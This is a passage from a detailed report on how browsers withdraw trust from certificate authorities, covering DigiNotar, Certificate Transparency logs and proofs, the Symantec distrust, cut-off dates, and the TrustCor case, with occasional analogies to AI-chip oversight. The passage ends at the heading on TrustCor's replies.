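After a call with VASCO's board, the state took over daily operation of DigiNotar's certificate systems that weekend. Dirkx calls this a leap in the dark, since the legal basis was unsettled and officials did not know what other services the company provided. According to the inspectorate, the state wanted to keep revocation and record-keeping going while customers moved to other CAs, to show that it was in charge, and to protect the rest of PKIoverheid. Officials feared that browser makers would otherwise reject every certificate under the state's root, including those from other companies.

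Although the government was running DigiNotar, it had no say over which certificates browsers accepted. Microsoft planned to block DigiNotar's certificates through an automatic Windows update on Tuesday 6 September. Officials feared that this would cut the links between computers that exchanged tax, payment and court data, and nobody had a list of which organisations used which certificates. If officials called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, they would lose the public's trust, but if they called them unsafe, they might cause the disruption themselves.

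They asked Microsoft for more time. Microsoft hesitated, partly because other companies were already blocking DigiNotar and it did not want to look slower to protect its users. On Monday morning it agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for one week, while the rest of the world received it automatically. It then backed out of a joint press release because it did not want to appear to take security instructions from a government. Unlike Mozilla's exemption, this delay put most of the added risk on the country that had asked for it.

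Customers used the week to find new suppliers. The government left each organisation to arrange its own move but sent seven teams of specialists to help municipalities. The other CAs served customers in the order they applied. Lawyers still had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and the bar association went back to exchanging paper with the courts. When the automatic update reached Dutch computers on 13 September, it caused only limited disruption, according to a second letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, though some organisations had held it back to gain more time.

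### Supervisor and customer at once

The government both supervised DigiNotar and depended on it, and parts of the government then disagreed over how quickly to drop the company. The interior ministry wanted to move gradually to other CAs, but OPTA, the regulator, ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of certificates for legal signatures at noon on 14 September. DigiNotar then had to revoke all of those certificates within two weeks. Professional bodies for notaries and bailiffs sued to keep theirs until replacements arrived, and lost. Dirkx reports that other government organisations also took OPTA to court, and criticises the regulator for paying too little attention to continuity.

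OPTA's reasoning was close to Mozilla's. The trustee pointed out that Fox-IT had found no proof of any false certificate for legal signatures, but OPTA answered that it did not need proof, because an intruder who had controlled the server could have made such a certificate at any time. The trustee also complained that Fox-IT had been working for DigiNotar. OPTA replied that any bias would have made the findings too favourable to DigiNotar. Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013) saw no reason to doubt Fox-IT's work either.

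A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. The company's certificates for government use and legal signatures were all invalid by 28 September, and most of the others by 1 November. The tax and customs service kept using some of its DigiNotar certificates after adding safeguards and judging the remaining risk to be minimal. Doing without DigiNotar had been hard from the start. Fox-IT could not examine two of the company's systems because the tax and customs service could not spare them.

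OPTA could be strict because its work did not depend on DigiNotar's certificates, whereas the ministry was responsible for services that did. A government that both inspected AI chips and ran its own services on them would also be tempted to delay, as Estonia was in 2017 over the chips in its identity cards. Giving the decision to a body with no services to keep running would help, but somebody would still bear the burden of switching. Most Dutch organisations switched within weeks. The cabinet's plans included installing spare certificates in advance so that systems could change over quickly. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent would be spare hardware from a second manufacturer, which is far more expensive to keep than spare certificates.

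## How does Certificate Transparency expose wrongly issued certificates?

In 2011 nobody, including DigiNotar, could list every certificate that DigiNotar's keys had signed. Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that makes such a list possible. Three Google engineers published its first specification as RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes logs that anyone can read and that an operator cannot alter without leaving evidence. A CA can still sign a false certificate, but the logs give the domain's owner a good chance of finding out.

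CAs had little reason to log certificates voluntarily. Logging meant a lot of work, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, and it did not make a CA's own customers safer, because an attacker could go to another CA. Browser makers solved this by refusing certificates without evidence of logging.

### From the CA to the browser

A CA usually logs a certificate just before issuing it:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the contents of the final certificate plus an extra field that makes browsers reject it. Once the CA signs it, a false precertificate counts as misissuance even if the final version never appears.
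2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the chain of certificates up to a root that the log accepts. The log checks the chain, which keeps out spam and ties each entry to a CA. It does not check whether the domain's owner ordered the certificate.
3. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is the operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay, which is typically up to 24 hours.
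4. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate and signs it.
5. The browser has a list of approved logs and their public keys, and checks the SCTs' signatures along with the rest of the certificate.

Chrome requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two organisations must run those logs. Two SCTs will be enough for every new certificate once the maximum lifetime falls to 100 days in March 2027. If the SCTs are missing, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*. Treitz and Künnemann (2026) found in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave also enforce CT.

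Chrome stops enforcing the requirement if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs. Otherwise, an old copy of the browser would start rejecting good certificates as new logs replaced those on its outdated list. This exception leaves people with badly outdated browsers without the protection.

### Eight certificates in a tree

An operator could quietly delete an entry from an ordinary list. CT logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value depends on every entry below it. Suppose a log holds eight certificates, d0 to d7. It hashes each one to get h0 to h7, then hashes neighbouring values together until only one is left:

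```
                     top hash
                /                \
           h0123                  h4567
          /     \                /     \
       h01       h23          h45       h67
       / \       / \          / \       / \
     h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
```

Here h01 is the hash of h0 and h1 together, h0123 is the hash of h01 and h23 together, and so on. The log's operator regularly signs the top hash together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, commits the operator to the log's entire contents, because changing even one letter of d2 would change h2, h23, h0123 and the top hash.

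Someone who has d2 and the signed tree head can confirm that d2 is in the log without downloading the other seven certificates. They need only three hashes from the operator, **h3, h01 and h4567**, which make up the inclusion proof:

1. Hash d2 to get h2, then hash h2 with h3 to get h23.
2. Hash h01 with h23 to get h0123.
3. Hash h0123 with h4567, and compare the result with the signed top hash.

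If they match, d2 is in the log. The operator cannot invent three hashes that produce a match for a missing certificate, because that would require breaking SHA-256, the hash function the logs use.

Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a log with n entries needs about log2(n) hashes per proof. In 2025 one of DigiCert's logs had 1.25 billion entries, according to the mailing-list thread *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025). An inclusion proof for a log that size needs at most 31 hashes of 32 bytes each, less than a kilobyte in total.

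A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the tree head when the log had six entries, and now sees a tree head for eight entries. The operator supplies h0123, h45 and h67. Hashing h0123 with h45 should give the old top hash. Hashing h45 with h67 gives h4567, and hashing h0123 with h4567 should give the new top hash. Both results match only if the six old entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

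*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), the 2021 revision by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, keeps the same tree and adds step-by-step procedures for checking proofs. The maximum length of a consistency proof is log2(n), rounded up, plus one. Treitz and Künnemann know of no implementation that has adopted version 2, so the web still runs on the 2013 protocol with later changes.

### Why a domain's owner can spot a false certificate

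A false certificate for a bank looks like a genuine one, but the bank can tell them apart because it knows which certificates it ordered. Most domain owners leave searching the logs to a monitor, a service that downloads every new entry, recomputes the top hash to make sure nothing is missing, and alerts its customers when their names appear. Cloudflare's monitor covers more than 650,000 customer domains, according to Yang and Nakarikanti in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*.

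An intruder who broke into a CA today would have to either log the false certificate, where the victim might see it, or skip the logs and have the major browsers reject it. Adrian (2025), in *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors*, argues that this has made CAs much less attractive targets than they were in the early 2010s, and notes that most removals now follow repeated rule-breaking instead of stolen keys. CT also raises p, the chance of exposure, for a CA that is tempted to keep quiet, as DigiNotar did, because the evidence is already public when the CA decides whether to own up.

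### How a timestamp defeats backdating

Browsers also rely on SCTs to apply cut-off dates to distrusted CAs, because a CA can backdate its own certificates but not a timestamp that an outside log has signed.

In 2025 Google lost confidence in two CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) set a cut-off at the end of 31 July, and Chrome would keep accepting their certificates if the earliest SCT was from that day or before. Suppose one of these CAs had signed a certificate on 5 August and backdated it to 20 July. The certificate would still have needed SCTs, and honestly run logs would have stamped them 5 August. The CA could not have reused SCTs from July either, because a log's signature covers the contents of one particular certificate.

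If a CA has broken the rules too often, the browser maker can set a cutoff date some weeks ahead so that customers have time to renew once more before they move. After a break-in, it can set the cutoff just before the intruder arrived. Had CT existed in 2011, browsers could have rejected every certificate DigiNotar logged after 30 June, the day before the intruder reached its signing servers' network, and Dutch ministries could have kept their older certificates for the time being. This would have depended on Fox-IT dating the break-in correctly.

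A log operator could help a CA cheat by signing a false time. Adrian knows of no case of this happening. He suggests that browsers could respond by requiring every SCT in a certificate to predate the cut-off, so that several operators would have to collude. Chrome has also used the method against GLOBALTRUST and Entrust.

Programs other than browsers are a bigger practical difficulty. Many of them, especially on Linux, also rely on Mozilla's list of roots. SSLMate's *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* warned that a program that can only accept or reject a root, without checking dates, must either keep trusting the CA completely or break sites whose certificates Firefox still accepts.

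### Somebody has to look

A logged certificate can still go unnoticed for a long time. Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitor, yet it took more than eighteen months to learn of the first certificate that Fina issued for 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare blamed three failings of its own: its monitor did not send alerts for certificates that named an IP address, it had no good filter for the huge number of legitimate certificates issued for its names, and because of this noise it had not turned on alerts for all its domains. Outsiders spotted the certificates, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged the first two reports.

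Ordinary domain owners depend on outside monitors, which also miss certificates. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which researchers searched popular monitors for certificates belonging to 6,000 randomly chosen domains. No monitor gave complete results for every domain, and between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing. The researchers counted certificates for subdomains as relevant, so these figures don't measure how many forged certificates for a bank's main address would go unnoticed.

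Sun and colleagues then compared six active monitors and found 14 potential flaws. One search service treated capital and small letters as different, though browsers do not. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", and a search for the usual spelling would not have found it. These particular flaws may be gone, since the main trial took place in early 2020 and the researchers told the monitors' operators about them. Using several monitors gives an owner some protection, because a certificate that one overlooks will often turn up in another.

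Logs can receive heavy traffic without close scrutiny. Valsorda (2025), in *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, reviewed two new programs for reading logs and found that both only collected domain names, without checking the tree heads' signatures or whether entries were really in the tree. Valsorda guesses that a large share of log reading, perhaps most of it, is done just to collect names. Attackers can use these names to look for a company's forgotten servers.

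### When a log fails or its operator cheats

A dishonest log operator could issue an SCT and never add the certificate to the tree. Browsers would accept the certificate, but monitors would never see it. A browser could detect the omission by asking the log for an inclusion proof, but none of the browsers for which Treitz and Künnemann found information does so. Asking takes time and would tell the log's operator which sites a person visits.

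An operator could also keep two versions of the tree and show each to different people. Every reader would see a log that only grew, so consistency proofs would pass. Readers can detect this only by comparing tree heads, which the 2013 specification calls gossip. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different top hashes prove misconduct, and the operator cannot deny its own signature. The specification left the method of comparison to a later document. Eight years later, RFC 9162 acknowledged that a misbehaving log could still get around the checks, and that users had to treat each log as a trusted third party.

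Google at first limited the danger by requiring an SCT from one of its own logs. It dropped the rule in April 2022, after introducing SCT auditing (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*). If users have agreed to it, Chrome now sends a random sample of the SCTs it encounters to a Google service, which checks whether the logs contain the certificates they were supposed to add.

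Treitz and Künnemann tested these defences with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for every possible attack. They asked whether CT always leaves enough evidence to identify whoever caused a browser to accept a false certificate, without blaming anyone innocent. Basic CT does so only if the log operators are honest. Adding SCT auditing removes the need for that assumption, but adding gossip does not. In practice, auditing is weaker than in the model, because a certificate used against a handful of people may never enter Google's sample.

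The failures so far look like accidents. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 ended the log's working life:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The log never added a certificate for which it had issued an SCT | 6 |
| It added certificates too late | 5 |
| It was unavailable for several days | 5 |
| It signed inconsistent tree heads | 4 |
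| Lost data, an inconsistent entry, a compromised private key | 1 each |

Ayer attributed at least six of the failures to logs that accepted certificates faster than they could add them, and another six to unsuitable databases. One failure involved a security compromise.

In 2021, these checks caught an error of a single bit. Ayer's monitor found that the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 did not produce the top hash that the log had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the mismatch to the hash of one entry, where a hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably flipped the bit. The operator could not repair the log because it had already signed the wrong value. No website was affected, because every certificate also had an SCT from at least one other log.

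This redundancy works only while there are enough independent operators. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reported that five organisations ran the logs holding most of the world's certificates. Some log operators, such as DigiCert and the non-profit Let's Encrypt, are also CAs.

### The static design

Static logs, a newer design, avoid many of these breakdowns. A static log publishes its tree as ordinary files, called tiles, which never change once they are full. Monitors download the tiles and calculate proofs themselves, whereas a traditional log keeps its entries in a database and calculates a proof whenever someone requests one. According to the design's specification, C2SP's *The Static Certificate Transparency API*, CAs submit certificates as before and browsers need no changes.

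A static log must also give each entry its place in the tree before it returns an SCT, which makes it less likely that an entry will be left out. Chrome began accepting SCTs from static logs in March 2025. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) set the maximum merge delay for these logs at one minute, so a false certificate should become visible almost at once. Ayer estimates that storing data in tiles, signing the new tree head before issuing an SCT, and guarding against configuration mistakes would together have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

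Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) found static logs cheaper to run and easier to download than traditional ones. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its traditional logs in February 2026, and Let's Encrypt now runs only static ones. Chrome at first still required one SCT from a traditional log, partly to give monitors time to adapt, but its current policy does not.

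Not every monitor has adopted static logs. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* calls the design a step backward and disputes Let's Encrypt's claim that the old logs cost nearly a million dollars a year, putting the storage itself at $27,600. A monitor that ignores static logs will miss any certificate that appears only there.

### Certificates outside the browser, and keys outside the log

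A CA that wanted to deceive a program other than a browser could often skip the logs. Most programs that look up addresses through services like 1.1.1.1 do not require SCTs. Fina logged its certificates anyway, and Cloudflare called their discovery "a lucky one".

Developers cannot simply copy Chrome's rules into their own software. To enforce CT, a program needs an up-to-date list of approved logs, and Chrome forbids other applications from using its list for this purpose. Some applications had used the list without permission and broke badly when Google changed it.

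CAs are logging more of the certificates they sign. DigiCert has logged all its public website certificates, including test certificates, since June 2026, and cites Google's root program policy as the reason.

Even a complete log records only what a CA signed, not whether the CA checked who was requesting the certificate, where it kept its signing key, or whether someone had copied that key. The logs could not confirm Fina's statement that it had destroyed the private keys for the 1.1.1.1 certificates. Similarly, a log of chip endorsements could not show whether a factory had kept copies of the chips' private keys.

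## How did browsers withdraw trust from an authority as large as Symantec?

DigiNotar's customers were mostly Dutch, and browsers could reject it within days. Symantec, an American security company, was much harder to remove. It had bought several of the web's oldest CAs, including VeriSign and Thawte, and in January 2015 its brands accounted for more than 30% of all valid website certificates. Two years later that share had fallen, but Symantec still issued 42% of the certificates that Firefox checked. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces the Google proposal that gives both figures. Google warned that the second figure overstated the likely disruption because busy sites count heavily in it. Symantec claimed that it secured more than 80% of the world's online shopping transactions.

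### Test certificates and unsupervised partners

In 2015 Google told Symantec about a certificate for google.com that Google had not ordered. Symantec's staff had issued it while testing their systems. Symantec investigated and reported 23 such certificates, covering five organisations. Google then found more using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec searched again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. The industry's rules had allowed test certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014, but Symantec kept issuing them after that. The company dismissed three employees over the test certificates.

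Google was troubled that Symantec could not count its own mistakes even after an audit. Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016, well before it required the same of other certificate authorities. Browser makers later used that date to separate Symantec's riskier certificates from the rest.

The next discovery also came from the logs. On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the researcher whose monitor later caught the one-bit error in a log, published a list of about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) gave Symantec's account of the 127 it was responsible for. All 127 came from CrossCert, a Korean company that was one of four partners able to check applicants and issue certificates in Symantec's name. Nothing in a certificate showed that a partner had issued it.

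Symantec's software had flagged the 127 certificates as faulty, but CrossCert's managers authorised their staff to override the warnings, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides. Symantec relied on yearly audits to check whether its partners followed the rules. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, whose accuracy Symantec confirmed, shows that these audits provided little protection. CrossCert had cut the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until 2017. A second partner, Certisur, had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. At a third, Certsuperior, the auditor found an insecure network and poorly trained staff issuing certificates. Symantec made Certsuperior fix these faults but did not check the certificates it had already issued.

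Symantec had also given some customers their own intermediate certificates. One customer, the bank UniCredit, broke the rules for months without a proper audit. Symantec eventually told UniCredit to stop issuing certificates, but revoked the intermediate only after the bank had issued one more. In another case, Symantec signed a key belonging to the US government's certificate system, so browsers accepted certificates from that entire system, even though Mozilla had never admitted it to its root store.

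### 127 certificates or 30,000?

Google announced in March 2017 that Symantec had misissued at least 30,000 certificates, up from a reported 127. Symantec replied the next day that the figure was 127, that no consumer had suffered harm, and that Google's statements were "exaggerated and misleading". The blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces the reply.

Mozilla's record suggests where the two numbers came from. It lists 127 confirmed cases at CrossCert, and it shows that Symantec had promised to recheck more than 10,000 CrossCert certificates and review more than 20,000 from the other three partners. Google's 30,000 is close to that total. Nobody could vouch for the checks on these certificates, though many of the certificates may have been sound. Symantec was right that nobody had shown all 30,000 to be faulty, but a browser could not tell which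 ones were faulty, and CrossCert's records of its telephone checks were too incomplete to settle the question. The review of the other partners' certificates relied on records that those partners had kept themselves.

Symantec had a reasonable defence on several points. It cut off CrossCert's access on the day Ayer published his list, and the next day it revoked the 31 certificates still in use. It soon closed the partner program for website certificates. Mozilla recorded that this response was swift and comprehensive. The 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, so CrossCert's latest audit, which covered the year to June 2016, could not have caught them. Other CAs also appeared on Ayer's list. Symantec argued that revoking every certificate its partners had issued would disrupt thousands of organisations without removing any demonstrated danger. Jakob Bohm, a contributor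 to Mozilla's mailing list, said that Symantec, unlike the Chinese CA WoSign, had not deliberately deceived anyone.

The defence was weaker on supervision. Three of the four partners had issued extended validation (EV) certificates, for which a CA also checks the legal identity of the site's owner, without the required audit. Symantec knew this but had not reported it to Mozilla as misissuance. Symantec also wanted to reserve revocation for clear security risks, although the Baseline Requirements, which it had accepted, required a CA to revoke any certificate that it learned had broken them. Sleevi (2017), in *Google's past discussions with Symantec*, reports that Google cited GoDaddy and DigiCert as competitors that had obeyed this rule even when it disrupted their customers.

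### Four months of negotiation

Google's first proposal, of 23 March 2017, would have made Symantec's certificates steadily less useful. Chrome 59 would reject those valid for more than 33 months, and later versions would lower the limit until it reached nine months in Chrome 64. Newly issued certificates would also be limited to nine months. Chrome would stop displaying the owner's name for Symantec's EV certificates for at least a year. Customers would have had to replace most of their certificates early and renew more often than a competitor's customers did.

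Symantec responded on behalf of its largest customers, who it said could seldom discuss their security in public. Some had built Symantec's certificates into device firmware or mobile apps, which would fail if the server's certificate changed. Others did not know everything that depended on their certificates and expected to need months or even years just to plan a move. Symantec's full response is in the discussion that Markham opened with *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (2017).

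One participant there pointed out that a device with fixed firmware does not use Chrome's list of roots, so a server that talked only to such devices could keep its old certificate. The difficulty was with servers that had to work with both browsers and old devices, and the participant expected these to be few. Symantec did not provide a count of them.

Symantec offered more audits in place of Google's plan. Outside auditors would examine its EV certificates and its partners' work, and it would have a general audit every quarter until four in a row were clean. It would also recheck who controlled each domain after nine months. Browsers would keep accepting all its existing certificates in the meantime. Google's staff had already told Symantec's management that a company could game an audit by narrowing its scope, and CrossCert's audit was a recent example.

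The eventual compromise followed a suggestion that Google sent to Symantec's chief executive on 18 April. Another CA would check applicants and sign certificates on its own equipment, while Symantec kept the customers and the brand. Symantec would sign the other CA's intermediate certificates, so the new certificates would still chain to Symantec's roots and work on older devices. The other CA could not reuse any of Symantec's earlier checks, and it would be as accountable for mistakes in this work as for mistakes in its own business.

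The remaining argument was about dates. One version of Google's plan would have rejected the oldest certificates in August 2017, and Mozilla proposed 1 December. Google settled on April 2018, partly because many companies freeze changes to their systems at the end of the year. Alex Gaynor objected on Mozilla's list that four months was long enough to replace a certificate, and that a CA should not benefit from drawing out the process. J.C. Jones, another contributor, also favoured moving faster but thought Mozilla would gain little by acting alone, because it would have to explain for five months why sites that worked in Chrome were failing in Firefox. Mozilla followed Google's timetable to within a few weeks.

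Google ran the discussion through its public procedure for changes to Chrome, but skipped the formal approval step and treated the matter as a product decision.

### Three stages and a sale

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* sets out the three stages:

| Chrome version | General release | Symantec certificates it stopped accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | March 2018 | Those issued after 1 December 2017 |
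| 66 | April 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016 |
| 70 | October 2018, spread over several weeks | All the rest |

Chrome 65 affected hardly anyone, because the replacement system had opened on 1 December. After that, anyone who wanted a certificate from the old system needed a special agreement, intended for old devices. Chrome 66 dealt with the older certificates, which worried Google most. Symantec had not been required to log all of them, so nobody outside the company could be sure how many there were. The later ones, issued before 1 December, were in the logs, so Google could leave them until Chrome 70.

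Under Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018), administrators could switch off the distrust on their organisation's own computers from Chrome 66 until 1 January 2019. Google also made a lasting exception for a few intermediates that other companies ran under Symantec's roots with separate audits. By April 2017 the only such companies left in Symantec's program were Google and Apple. Google had a technical reason for the exception, since Symantec did not operate those intermediates, but it was also exempting its own.

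Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert rather than rebuild its own system. Symantec (2017) announced the sale on 2 August 2017, six days after Google published the final plan, at a price of about $950 million in cash and roughly 30% of DigiCert's shares. The deal closed on 31 October, according to a second announcement by Symantec (2017). DigiCert thus became the outside CA that the plan required. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) limited new certificates to 13 months if they relied on Symantec's earlier checks.

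The sale made the move easier for customers, who could deal with the same brands and get free replacement certificates. It also reduced the penalty for Symantec. DigiNotar's owner was left with a bankrupt subsidiary, whereas Symantec's shareholders received a large sum and a stake in the successor. The distrust presumably lowered the sale price, though by how much is unknown. The owner of another large CA could still conclude that its customer list would keep much of its value even if browsers stopped trusting the CA.

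### How many sites were ready?

Site owners were slow to react. In December 2017 the security company Rapid7 (2017) counted nearly 525,000 certificates that the April stage would invalidate. Two months later *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018) applied Chrome's test to the million most popular sites, with and without "www". Among roughly a million addresses that offered encrypted connections, 11,510 would fail in April, including icloud.com and tesla.com, and another 91,627 in October. *Are you ready for the Symantec distrust* found only 1,321 for April and 6,882 for October at about the same time, but its author had checked only main domains and warned that the count was too low.

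Later estimates came from Mozilla (2018), which was preparing the same change for Firefox 60, and from DigiCert, in Rowley's *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust* (2018). The samples differed somewhat, so the table shows the trend more reliably than the exact rate.

| Date in 2018 | Source | Still to replace before the spring stage | Still to replace before the final stage |
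|---|---|---|---|
| February | *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| March | Mozilla | about 1% | – |
| May | Mozilla | under 0.15% | – |
| July | Mozilla | – | 3.5% |
| September | Rowley | – | 1–2% |
| October | Mozilla | – | well over 1% |

Mozilla considered the last figure too high, so it postponed the final stage from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64. It acknowledged in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* that the delay added risk for its users. Google kept to its October date but introduced the change gradually, starting with a small share of Chrome users. DigiCert reported that it had by then replaced more than five million certificates.

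Many site owners apparently replaced their certificates only when a deadline was close. In the two months before Firefox 60 came out, the share of unprepared sites fell by more than four fifths. Chrome's developer tools had shown warnings since October 2017, but ordinary visitors and owners with no reason to look there would not have seen them.

### Was Symantec too big to fail?

The phrase "too big to fail" comes from banking, where a government may rescue a reckless bank because its collapse would hurt too many others. Participants in the Mozilla discussion used it about Symantec. Researchers had already described a similar problem on the web, which a 2016 paper cited in *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018) calls "too-big-to-be-revoked". The more sites depend on a CA, the more of them a browser would break by removing it, so a large CA has less reason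 to fear removal.

The certificate market can make a large CA even harder to remove. Choosing a careful CA does little for a site's security, but the owner faces disruption if browsers remove the CA that issued the site's certificate. An owner who mainly wants to avoid disruption therefore has a reason to buy from the largest CA, and each such purchase increases the number of sites that its removal would disrupt.

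Browsers moved more slowly against Symantec because of its size. Twenty-one months passed between Ayer's list and Chrome 70, whereas Mozilla acted against DigiNotar on the day it learned of the false certificate. The two cases are not quite comparable, because attackers were using DigiNotar's certificate and nobody had shown that anyone was exploiting Symantec's. But Google cited the scale of Symantec's business as a reason for going slowly, and the final plan dropped the nine-month limit and the penalty for EV certificates. Richard Wang of WoSign, which browsers had distrusted the year before, supported Symantec, saying that WoSign's smaller customer base was still replacing certificates after nearly six months.

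Browsers could withdraw trust from Symantec despite its size mainly because its customers could leave. A certificate from another CA did the same job for most websites, and DigiCert offered free replacements. As the deadlines approached, withdrawing trust became less disruptive. In February 2018 the final stage would have broken about 9% of the encrypted addresses in the scan; by the autumn it would have broken between 1% and 2% of popular sites. Each owner who moved left fewer sites for browsers to break, which gave the remaining owners more reason to believe that browsers would carry out the threat.

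If site owners instead expect browser makers to give in, they keep their existing certificates, and distrust would then disrupt so many sites that browser makers may have to give in. A firm public date and agreement among competitors helped to prevent this. Google had noted in its first proposal that when only one browser rejects a CA, users tend to blame the browser. When Microsoft published its plan to distrust Symantec's certificates, it listed Google, Mozilla and Apple as having announced similar plans, so a visitor who met an error could not avoid it by switching to another major browser.

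Even so, the threat nearly failed at the last stage, when Mozilla delayed because one or two sites in a hundred were still using Symantec certificates. Browser makers would have found it far harder to keep to a date if Symantec's customers had had no other CA to use. A regulator would face the same difficulty with a dominant maker of AI chips. The sale also made DigiCert a much larger CA, which browsers would find harder to remove.

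### Refusing only new certificates

Google has since relied on cut-off dates, which don't affect existing certificates. In June 2024 it announced one for Entrust, an American CA with a long record of breaking rules and failing to keep its promises to improve, and the cut-off took effect that November. Like Symantec, Entrust then sold its public certificate business to a competitor, in this case Sectigo.

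Google treated Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock the same way in 2025. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures and missed commitments and does not allege a break-in at either CA. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, an industry blog post, argues that this pattern is typical: a CA reports a superficial cause, promises a repair, fails to deliver it and then repeats the mistake. Google gave two months' notice of the cut-off. Some of the affected certificates named Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, as the issuing organisation.

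The change was considerably easier for site owners than the one in 2018. They could switch to another CA at their normal renewal date, or renew once more before the deadline and switch later. Companies that used these CAs on internal networks could set their computers to trust the roots, with no expiry date like the one in January 2019. Visitors to existing sites saw no warnings, which also helps security because people who see many false alarms learn to click past them.

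Google could also act faster. Because removing the CA disrupted third parties so little, Google no longer needed a long transition or a buyer for the CA's business. Having many customers now protects a CA much less, since removing it no longer breaks their sites on a particular day. But a penalty that causes the browser maker so little trouble is also easier to impose on weak evidence.

Users bore the remaining risk, because a certificate issued just before the 2025 cut-off could run until early September 2026. If the CA had failed to check the applicant properly, Chrome would keep accepting the certificate unless somebody noticed the fault and had it revoked. Google was in effect judging the two CAs unfit to issue new certificates, but trusting their existing ones for another thirteen months. That is defensible when the complaint concerns poor management and anyone can inspect the certificates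 in public logs.

A cut-off also leaves the CA with less reason to behave well. It must still answer security reports and revoke faulty certificates, but it can no longer win new business from browser users. The Chrome Root Program tried to address this by warning both CAs that it expected them to follow its policy until their roots were removed from the list. If they did not, Google might remove the roots sooner or accept the CAs' certificates only for certain domains. Either measure would also hurt some of the customers the cut-off was meant to protect.

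This method would have worked badly against Symantec in 2017. Google was mainly concerned about certificates already in use, and some of the oldest had never been logged. Certificates also lasted much longer. One issued for 33 months in November 2017 would have remained valid until August 2020. Chrome could have stopped Symantec from issuing more, but its users would have depended on the partners' doubtful checks for nearly three more years.

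## Can an authority lose trust without a known fraudulent certificate?

Browser makers have withdrawn trust from two CAs that nobody has shown to have signed a fraudulent certificate. They dropped TrustCor, a small CA registered in Panama, in 2022 over its ties to a company that had distributed spyware. In 2026 they acted against eMudhra, an Indian CA, because it had made eight signing keys that anyone could work out. By contrast, DigiNotar's intruder forged hundreds of certificates, and one of Symantec's partners issued 127 that broke the rules.

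### The evidence against TrustCor

Early in 2022, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and several colleagues found spyware in some Android apps. The apps' developers had built in a software kit from Measurement Systems, a Panamanian company, that tracked the apps' users. Google banned the kit from its app store. On 8 November, Reardon posted to Mozilla's mailing list about links between Measurement Systems and TrustCor. Clint (2022) of Apple's root program quoted the post in a later message.

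Vostrom Holdings had registered Measurement Systems' web domains and trustcor.co, which led to TrustCor's own site. Vostrom did business as Packet Forensics, which sells products for lawful wiretapping. Measurement Systems and TrustCor had registered in Panama a month apart with the same officers. Reardon believed these officers served only three companies in all, so they were probably not people a local registration agent routinely lists as officers.

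Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, also reported a technical link. TrustCor ran an encrypted email service called MsgSafe, and a trial version of the MsgSafe Android app contained the Measurement Systems kit. The kit's code was scrambled to hinder inspection in every other app the researchers had examined, but it was readable in MsgSafe, which suggested that whoever added it had unusually close access to the kit's makers.

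Reardon had found no sign that TrustCor had issued a false certificate. Google studied TrustCor's website certificates and found no clear rule violations either, but it listed further "coincidences". TrustCor was its auditor's only publicly trusted CA client. The audit statements described operations in Toronto, while TrustCor's own documents put its data centres in Phoenix. Clint added that the company's listed address seemed to be a row of shops with a UPS Store, and that business records showed it had ceased activity in Ontario in 2016.

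### TrustCor's replies

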